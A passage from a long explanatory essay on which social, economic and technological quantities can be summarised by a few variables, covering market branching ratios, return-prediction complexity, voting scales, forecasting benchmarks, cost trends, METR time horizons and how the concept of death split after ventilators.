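If trades have no influence on one another, the true value of n is zero. Suppose such trades arrive at random, at an average of 50 a minute in quiet periods and 150 in busy ones, and the two kinds of period are equally common. The mean count per minute is then 100 and the variance is 100 + 50², or 2,600, so the shortcut gives n = 0.80.

Allowing μ to vary still leaves n uncertain. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026) reports that models with faster or slower changes in μ can fit the same data about equally well but give different values of n. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (2026) finds that, in models with n close to 1 and events that have long-lasting influence, the data can be enough to estimate μ but not how far n is from 1. According to *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), an estimate of exactly 1 indicates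 changing conditions, a wrong model or a numerical problem rather than a critical market.

It seems safe to say that a lot of trading responds to other trading. The claim that markets are critical is much weaker, because it depends on telling a branching ratio of 0.9 from one of 0.99, and estimates are least reliable in that range. These models also describe only when events happen, so even a ratio very close to 1 would not remove the market and industry factors, though it would make bursts of activity harder to summarize.

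### How many parameters does a forecast need?

Economists have usually tried to predict the market's return using models with a handful of parameters. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that such models miss most of what can be predicted. They started with 15 standard variables, such as interest rates and dividend yields, and created up to 12,000 new ones by feeding random mixtures of the originals into sine and cosine functions. They then fitted a model with one parameter for each new variable, using as little as 12 months of data.

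Kelly and colleagues proved that under their assumptions, once a model has more parameters than observations, adding more improves its expected performance on new data. In US data from 1926 to 2020, using such models to decide when to hold shares improved the annual Sharpe ratio by about 0.47 over simply holding them. This strategy also reduced holdings before 14 of 15 recessions. A few forces might drive the market through a complicated function that takes many parameters to approximate, and they do not conclude that there are thousands of forces.

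Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, offers a simpler explanation. When a model of this kind has more parameters than months of data, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns it was trained on:

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂.

Each weight depends on how closely that month's predictors resemble today's. Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so the latest months are the most similar and get the largest weights. The model therefore buys after prices have risen, an old strategy called momentum, and holds less when the predictors are volatile. That strategy happened to do well in the past.

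To check this, Nagel altered the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. The model's trades still relied on rises continuing, and lost money. Nagel also scrambled the predictors, removing most of their information about returns but keeping their persistence and the timing of their volatile periods. The model did almost as well as it had with the original predictors.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, found a related fault. The 12,000 variables did not average to zero, so a model without a constant term could use them to track the market's past average return. When they centred the variables, the model lost its forecasting power and did worse than the plain historical average.

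Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or results, and distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity. Their work with Chen goes further and argues that returns are far more predictable than any forecast suggests. A large model fits some of the noise in its training data, which makes its forecasts worse. If returns were pure noise, its R² (the share of variance it explains) would be about −L on new data, where L can be calculated from the predictors alone. A higher score is therefore evidence of a real signal, and the true R² must be at least

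(R² + L) / (1 + L).

For example, if L is 1 and the model scores −0.6, the true R² is at least 0.2. Chen and colleagues report a lower bound of about this size for US market returns, even though the forecasts had negative scores.

The calculation assumes that the noise is always equally strong, but real markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods. Even if the bound is right, a pattern that nobody can recover from the available data is not useful as a summary.

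Other work suggests when complexity might help. Laguerre shows that models with random variables can beat a constant forecast of zero if a strong enough penalty keeps their parameters small, though in some cases no penalty is enough. The signal must be even stronger if the relationship drifts over time. In the related problem of pricing many shares at once, *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) considered up to 2.4 million candidate variables for each month of data. With that many, a method that selected a small subset did better than one that used them all.

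Nagel's tests are strong evidence that the 12-month model did not learn thousands of relationships, because anything it learned from past returns had to pass through 12 weights. They do not rule out that a complex model could learn something useful from much more data.

### Do language models trade alike?

Traders who use the same few language models may start to behave alike, either by copying one another or by making the same mistakes independently.

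The evidence on copying is mixed. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their instructions. Nobody has yet tested which tendency is stronger in live markets.

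There is more evidence that models make similar judgements. In the simulated markets of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models such as GPT-3.5 and Grok 2, now several generations old, usually kept prices closer to an asset's underlying value than people do. Their final portfolios were also more alike than people's. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction-market study in which ten forecasting models provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. If the ten were equally accurate, that figure implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between their errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that trading signals models produced separately shared an optimistic bias.

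These results are compatible with the Federal Reserve's, because models that don't react to one another can still share training data and blind spots. Many individual errors cancel out in a market of varied traders, but shared errors push prices in the same direction. *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that similar models might all sell at once, but presents this as a plausible risk, not a measured effect.

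In Rice's figures, market-wide movement accounted for a smaller fraction of all price variation in the year to September 2026 than in any other window since 1990. That fraction should be growing if language models were already making most shares rise and fall together. But many other things affect it, and models could still be concentrating trades in particular shares or industries, which it would not show.

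## Politics and social outcomes: few dimensions, weak forecasts

A few numbers describe most of how votes in the US Congress vary together, as they do for share prices. In the 1980s the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed a method called NOMINATE, which reduces the hundreds of votes in a typical two-year Congress to a few scores for each member (McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, *X-Politics*, 2009). The first score usually places the member on a scale from liberal to conservative.

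A related method of Poole's places every member at a point on a flat map and draws a straight line across the map for each vote. It predicts that everyone on one side of the line voted yes and everyone on the other side voted no. A computer adjusts the points and lines to make as few mistakes as possible. Voteview, a website that publishes such scores, reports that a two-dimensional map correctly classifies 88 per cent of 15.7 million individual choices in the House and Senate. Many votes are lopsided, so always guessing that a member joined the larger side would be right about 67 per cent of the time. The map removes 64 per cent of the errors left by this guess.

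A member's position is close to being a natural latent. An analyst can estimate it from either half of the member's votes, and once the analyst knows it, seeing one half helps much less in predicting the other. Poole and Rosenthal found that most members' positions change little during their careers.

The computer draws each line after seeing how everyone voted, so the 88 per cent figure doesn't measure how well it forecasts votes. To predict next week's vote, you would also need to know where the line for that vote will fall, which depends on what is in the bill and how the parties view it.

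### What the scales measure

A scale can fit well for reasons that have little to do with what members believe. Suppose there are two equal parties, and on every vote 90 per cent of each party follows its leaders. A single scale with the parties at opposite ends will be right 90 per cent of the time, even if you can't predict members' private views on fishing from their views on taxes. Party loyalty can't be the whole explanation in Congress, because for much of the twentieth century the main scale put many southern Democrats between northern Democrats and Republicans, and they often voted with the Republicans.

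A majority party's leaders also tend to hold back bills that would split their members. Those issues then get few recorded votes, so they can't add a dimension to the map, however much members disagree about them.

The structure is much weaker among the public. The political scientist Philip Converse compared voters with candidates for Congress in 1958 and found that opinions on one issue predicted opinions on others much better among the candidates than among the voters. Some of this apparent weakness comes from noisy surveys. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed in 2008 that voters' views look much more stable when researchers average the answers to many questions.

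The meaning of the dimensions also changes over time. In the middle of the twentieth century, the second dimension mainly separated northern from southern Democrats over civil rights, a division that later largely merged into the first. The votes alone also don't determine which directions on the map should be its axes. Rotating the points and lines together leaves every classification unchanged, so two analysts could agree completely on members' relative positions and describe them with different axes.

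### From members' positions to policies

If politics had one dimension, a single number would predict policy fairly well. For example, if voters differ only in how much spending they want, and each prefers policies closer to their own favourite, that number is the middle voter's favourite level of spending. It beats any alternative in a majority vote, because everyone on one side of it will join the middle voter in opposing a move to the other side.

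Majorities can be less orderly when options don't fall on a line. Suppose three councillors have to choose between a park, a road and a school:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Road | School |
| Ben | Road | School | Park |
| Cara | School | Park | Road |

The park beats the road by two votes to one, the road beats the school, and the school beats the park. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. Someone who wants the park can first hold a vote between the road and the school, which the road wins, and then a vote between the road and the park.

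The same thing happens with two budgets that can take any value. Say Ana wants to spend 10 million on schools and 10 million on roads, Ben wants 16 and 10, and Cara wants 13 and 15. Each prefers whichever proposal is closer to their own favourite, measured as a straight line on a graph. The council starts with a compromise and votes on three changes:

| Schools, roads | Distance from Ana | From Ben | From Cara | Who votes for the change |
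|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 12 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | (starting point) |
| 13, 9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.0 | Ana and Ben |
| 18, 12 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 5.8 | Ben and Cara |
| 8, 17 | 7.3 | 10.6 | 5.4 | Ana and Cara |

Every change wins a majority, yet all three councillors like the final budget less than the one they started with.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when policies vary in two or more dimensions, a series of majority votes can normally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. He assumed only that voters' preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. So even if we knew exactly what every member of a legislature wanted, we couldn't predict from that alone what the legislature would do.

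Real legislatures do not wander like this, partly because of their rules. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers what happens when members vote on one dimension at a time, as they might if separate committees handled schools and roads. The council would then settle on the middle figure for each, 13 million for schools and 10 million for roads, because no change to just one of the budgets could win a majority.

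Geometry also limits how quickly the policy can wander from the centre. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control*, analyse this using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters on either side. One vote can move the policy further from the yolk's centre by at most the yolk's diameter, about 3.4 million in the council's case. Reaching an extreme budget would therefore take many votes, while a single vote can often bring the policy back. Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably produce results near the centre.

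A good summary of a legislature therefore has to include its members' positions, its rules and, in practice, who controls the agenda.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Social scientists usually see history run only once, which makes it hard to tell bad forecasting from real unpredictability. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem with a website, the Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The experimenters randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds". Each world started with no downloads, and participants saw only the counts from their own world.

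The group without download counts gave a measure of each song's appeal. In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than in that group. A song's share also differed more from world to world than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs seldom did very badly and the worst seldom did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

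Pólya's urn, a standard mathematical model, shows how imitation can do this. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of downloads so far. Each song's share eventually settles, but before the first listener chooses, every final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. Once 100 listeners have chosen, the outcome is mostly fixed. A song with 70 per cent at that point will probably end up within 5 percentage points of that share. The two download counts are a closed summary at every stage, because the probabilities of later counts depend only on them, but they result from chance choices that nobody could have predicted by studying the songs.

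The Music Lab's participants imitated one another less than this. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters swapped the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the very best ones recovered in the long run. Salganik, Dodds and Watts thought social influence was probably much stronger in real markets, where songs also have advertising and reviews.

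Observers in two different worlds could both learn what a hit is and how a song's popularity makes it more popular, but they would still disagree about which songs were hits. As with the critical magnet, they would share a description of the possible outcomes but not the particular outcome.

### Predicting individual lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested prediction with much richer data. It used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, in which interviewers questioned parents, teachers and the children themselves, and visited their homes. Participants in the challenge received 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes from around age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

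Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, scored entries from 160 teams. The best entries reached these values of R², the share of variance explained:

| Outcome | Best R², approximately |
|---|---|
| Child's school grades | 0.2 |
| Household's material hardship | 0.2 |
| Child's grit (perseverance) | 0.05 |
| Eviction | 0.05 |
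| Caregiver losing a job | 0.05 |
| Caregiver taking job training | 0.05 |

With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than if you guessed the average every time. The organisers also tried a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others.

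The teams used different methods, but their predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. This matters for shared concepts because agreement between learners that share the same data can be a poor guide to how much they have learned about the world.

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They published the final version in 2024. Their framework splits the error in two. Let X be everything recorded about a child, Y the child's grades, m(X) the true average for children with identical records, and f(X) the model's prediction. Then

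average of (Y − f(X))² = average of (Y − m(X))² + average of (m(X) − f(X))².

The first term on the right is irreducible error, which no algorithm can remove without new variables. The second is learning error, which arises because the model's predictions differ from the true averages.

Some of the irreducible error came from events after age nine. One boy, given the pseudonym Charles, attended an online school and moved his desk to the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15, and it recovered once his mother found out. Other errors came from things the survey had missed or measured crudely. A girl given the pseudonym Hennessey had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest option. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her average was 1.25, while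 the model had predicted 2.71.

Recording more about each child would reduce this kind of error but could make it harder for a model to learn. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a model would have 500,500 parameters to estimate from data on 2,121 children. Lundberg and colleagues did not measure how much of the total error came from each source. They suspect that low-dimensional summaries are "the exception rather than the norm" for predictions of this kind.

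Thousands of other variables added little to the four-variable model. This is compatible with the interviews, because a summary can keep nearly all the useful information in a data set and still leave the outcome mostly unpredictable. The Challenge also showed only that nobody could extract much more from a few thousand cases. The interviews suggest that the full details of a child's life contain much more that matters, but that these details differ for each child and are hard to learn from other children.

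### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people do. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions concern future values in existing data series, such as counts of armed conflicts, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On the market and platform questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median. In April, superforecasters still led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What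 ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores date from a single round in 2024. The institute has to estimate how the same people would do on today's questions, and it accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same new questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the best bots scored against a team of professional forecasters, where zero would mean a tie:

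| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are too small to show that the professionals were really better. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in another Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

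Prediction markets are harder to beat. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 human and AI forecasters and found none that reliably improved on that price after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

AI systems are weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts still rate them below top superforecasters on these questions. They have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Causal questions are even harder, because a bad economy might help a party win, and the bad economy might then continue after the election without the party having caused it. Nobody can rerun an election to check the answer, so the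 Forecasting Research Institute is testing forecasters on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing.

### What a good forecast reveals

A system can match the best human forecasters even if events are not very predictable. One that gives every fair coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads does as well as any superforecaster. Many tournament questions also cover only the next few months, and much of politics doesn't change in that time. Metaculus's spring tournament, for example, ran from January to April and asked about events that would be settled by the end of May.

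An accurate forecast also doesn't show that the forecaster has found a small summary. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. For one question, a system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, describes a live test in which removing a system's access to search made its error score 3.6 times worse. The model needed current details as well as whatever general knowledge of politics it had learned in training.

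Those details might be few for any one question. A forecaster could get most of what they need for one question from a recent poll, but may need a shipping record or a court filing for the next. Researchers could test directly whether a small summary is enough by restricting a forecaster to a fixed list of numbers for all questions and measuring how much less accurate the forecasts become. The four-variable model was roughly such a test for the Fragile Families outcomes. Tournament scores alone can't show whether a small summary is enough, because they don't measure how much information each forecast used.

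### Which social quantities can be summarised

Averages over many people are the most promising. If teenagers' grades typically differ from their group's average by 0.65 points, the average for 1,000 of them will typically be only about 0.02 from its expected value, provided the influences on them are independent. One boy's move to the basement hardly changes the average. But a recession or pandemic affects many teenagers at once, so its effects don't cancel out, and a good summary has to include it.

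Institutions with stable rules are also easy to summarise because people enforce the rules and plan around them, as they do with borders. A short description of how Congress works therefore predicts much about how a bill will move through it. Individual lives and hit songs have no comparable rules. A person's future depends on many facts particular to that life, and a song's success depends on early choices that could easily have gone another way.

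Political scales fall in between, because they can work for decades and then fail when a new issue divides the parties internally. Around 1850, slavery split both the Whigs and the Democrats into northern and southern wings, and the scale that had described votes in Congress stopped fitting them well. Within a few years the Whig party had collapsed and slavery had become the main dimension. In the mid-1840s, members' exact positions on the scale would have summarized past votes very well but given no indication of when the parties would break apart.

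## New technology: predictable trends, unpredictable content

When slavery became the main dimension of American politics, members of Congress still voted yes or no on bills, so the old method could describe them once someone recalculated the scale. New technology, by contrast, can change what there is to record. An economist summarising the world in 1980 could not have considered whether to include the number of smartphone apps.

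Coarse-graining groups the possible detailed states of a system. For a magnet or a board game, you can describe all of these states in advance. An atom-by-atom description of the Earth would also cover every future invention, since a smartphone is an arrangement of atoms. But nobody in 1980 could have said which arrangements were smartphones or why they would matter, so no description that people could use included smartphones as a variable.

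### Arguments that nobody can predict inventions

Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age prophet who predicts that someone will soon invent the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the prophet has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel.

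The argument holds for the full content of a discovery, but people can often predict part of it. Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict the atomic weight and density of gallium a few years before a chemist found it. Engineers can expect batteries to get cheaper without knowing how. Popper himself accepted that economists could predict what would happen under given conditions.

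The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues argue more broadly that nobody can list all the possible uses of a thing in advance. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or spear a fish if tied to a stick. No rule generates the rest of the list, and some uses depend on objects that don't exist yet. Kauffman concludes that the set of possibilities grows as living things evolve, so equations with a fixed set of variables cannot describe evolution. He and others have extended the argument to the economy.

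Succi (2022), in *The world beyond physics*, replies on behalf of physics. He agrees that nobody could predict a heart by following individual atoms, but thinks physicists can get further by tracking groups of atoms that move together. He estimates that grouping alone, with a billion to a trillion atoms treated as one particle, lets a simulation cover a period only about 30 to 100 times longer. The larger gains have to come from new effective forces between the groups, like those that guide a protein as it folds. Succi prefers this picture because it is simpler, but allows that Kauffman's may be right.

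Even if Succi is right about how nature could reach new structures, his explanation doesn't let an observer list them beforehand. A more practical reply for technology is that some quantities apply to inventions that do not exist yet. The economist William Nordhaus compared candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs by the price of a given amount of light. Any future lamp will also have such a price, however it works.

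### Trends in cost

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that aircraft got cheaper by a steady percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. In symbols, if x is cumulative production,

cost = a · x^(−b).

When b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation in 1965 about the number of components on a computer chip. In its general form, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

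Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart when production grows steadily. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by about 7 per cent every year, which also fits Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. A comparison quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019) ranks Wright's law first, with Moore's law not far behind.

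Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions if someone intervenes. If a government made production double every year, Wright's law would predict that the cost falls by 20 per cent a year, while Moore's law would still predict 7 per cent. A trend can therefore have an excellent forecasting record even when its cause is unknown.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied Moore's law to 53 technologies and asked how wrong its forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

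yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + μ + shock.

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and K is the typical size of a shock. A forecaster estimates μ from the last m years and extends the trend for τ more. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is

K² (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate one a year. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated trend. The forecast repeats that error every year, so this term grows faster and exceeds the τ term once τ is larger than m.

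Suppose a cost has been falling by about 10 per cent a year, K is also 10 per cent, and the forecaster has ten years of data. The best guess for twenty years ahead is 14 per cent of today's cost, but one standard error either way gives a range from 6 to 29 per cent. Two-thirds of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the trend exactly. In practice the forecaster also has to estimate K, which, with only five years of data, doubles the expected squared error measured in units of the estimated K.

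Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting past dates using only earlier data, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. The errors were larger than independent shocks would produce, so they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. With that change, the formula predicted the size of the errors well. When they divided each error by its predicted size, errors for many technologies and horizons followed the same distribution.

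This is good evidence that some aggregates are predictable even when the inventions behind them are not. A forecaster can also know how far to trust the forecast. But the test could only use technologies with years of cost records, which leaves out those that failed early and those nobody had yet invented. The model also assumes that μ stays constant.

### A single number for AI progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a similar summary measure for AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

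METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ t.

The horizon is the t at which success and failure are equally likely, or 2^(α/β). A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

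*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

A reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, helps show how much this number leaves out. It covers METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, and gives each model a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty. Overall, the time a task takes humans predicted its difficulty for AI well. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities and plotted them by release date, the points almost coincided with METR's original chart. Neither method uses release dates in the fitting, so the steady trend is not built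 into the calculation.

They also found that among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the length of the task hardly affects its difficulty. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on the chart.

If a model's horizon and a task's length alone determined the chance of success, and each attempt were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60 per cent of the time. The real figure is 83 per cent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even when the horizon and task length are known, the result of one attempt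 helps predict the next, because models have lasting strengths and weaknesses that task length doesn't capture.

### Where the time horizon stops working

Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, the results show only that its horizon is long. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Cotra (2026) mentions a model in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The choice of statistical method also matters more for long horizons. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier ones.

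Harder tasks help, but timing people on them is difficult, and METR has often had to use estimates instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the times by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, which could happen if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it had.

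Another difficulty is that METR's standard tasks have answers a computer can check. Developers can train models by trial and error much more easily on such tasks than on work that needs judgement. As with any measure that becomes a target, this may raise scores more than general ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but we cannot infer how quickly from the horizon for checkable tasks.

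*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark projections with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the projections from scores on another index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But METR also finds that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. One number could describe a fairly uniform set of software tasks, but describing everything AI is now used for would take several, and they might not grow at the same rate.

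### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what happened. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Other forecasts he discusses were also too slow:

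| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

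Part of the FrontierMath error arises because steady progress doesn't raise percentage scores in a straight line. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem double every three months. Its score would then go from 2 per cent to 4, 8, 14, 25, 40 and 57 per cent. Anyone who extended a straight line through the first few scores would greatly underestimate the later ones. Todd says he had not fully appreciated this.

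He had also been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasting is hard after a trend changes because the forecaster has only a short record of the new one, so in Farmer and Lafond's formula m is small and the τ²/m term is large. Their model also can't predict when the next change will come.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid AI progress. They estimated in February that real progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario, and raised this to about 75 per cent in July. Cotra guessed in January that the longest 50 per cent horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to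 her January guess, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

AI trends have been less predictable than this section's title might suggest. Still, forecasts of scores and revenue were mostly off by months or a few years, while the researchers' median forecast for mathematics was off by nearly three decades. People could predict from the rising time horizon that models would soon manage longer tasks, but not which open problems they would solve.

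### Old concepts and new cases

An invention can also separate things that a familiar concept had always treated as one. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain activity all stopped for good within minutes of one another. A doctor could recognise death from the loss of any one of them, and knowing that someone had died explained why the others were absent too. Death was very close to a natural latent for an everyday concept. A doctor who defined it by the heart and one who defined it by the brain would almost never have disagreed about whether a patient was dead.

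Mechanical ventilators made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating for days or longer after their brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that doctors declare such patients dead. Under a model American law of 1981, which most states adopted in some form, a person is dead if either their circulation and breathing or all functions of their entire brain have irreversibly stopped. New Jersey later allowed families to reject the brain criterion on religious grounds.

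In December 2013, doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead by the brain criterion after complications from surgery. Her family moved her, still on a ventilator, to New Jersey, where she was legally alive until June 2018. She has two death certificates, dated four and a half years apart. A neurologist later argued that she had stopped meeting the brain criterion, but even if every doctor had accepted the original diagnosis, she would still have been legally dead in California and alive in New Jersey.

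Before ventilators, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would have guaranteed that the two doctors' concepts of death were nearly the same variable. The exception, a beating heart with a dead brain, was so rare that it barely affected the theorem's averages, as with the ring-shaped groups in Go. Ventilators then made that combination common in intensive care, even though no opponent was looking for it.

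Both definitions of death fitted the records from before ventilators, so more of those records could not have settled which was right. It would have helped to know why people cared whether a patient was dead, for example because it determines when treatment should stop. But people who knew all of this still disagreed, and lawmakers had to choose.

AI models face new cases whenever people use them after their training data ends. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models on news and scientific abstracts up to a cutoff date and tested them on later text. They compared these models with others whose training text included the later period. The models with older data predicted the later text less accurately, and the gap widened as the text got further from the cutoff. Making the models larger did not solve the problem, but continuing to train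 them on new text as it appeared reduced it.

Words that were new since the cutoff were especially hard to predict the first time they appeared in a document, but much easier the second time. This suggests that models can start using a new term after seeing it in context, as a reader would. The models were small by current standards, and today's systems can also look up recent events. Much of the later text was difficult because it mentioned new people and events, so the study doesn't measure how often an old concept had split.

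A new word at least warns readers that something has changed, but the word "dead" stayed the same after ventilators arrived. A model trained only on medical records from 1940 would have no basis for treating a patient on a ventilator as an unusual case. Whether it classified the patient as dead would depend on which sign of death it had learned to use, loss of heart function or loss of brain function.

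## What is known about the concepts models learn

A model's answers about patients in its 1940 records would not show whether it recognises death by the heart or by the brain. To find out, researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity or give it a new kind of case. They have tried both methods on real models, mostly with everyday objects and simple simulated worlds.

### How researchers measure shared concepts

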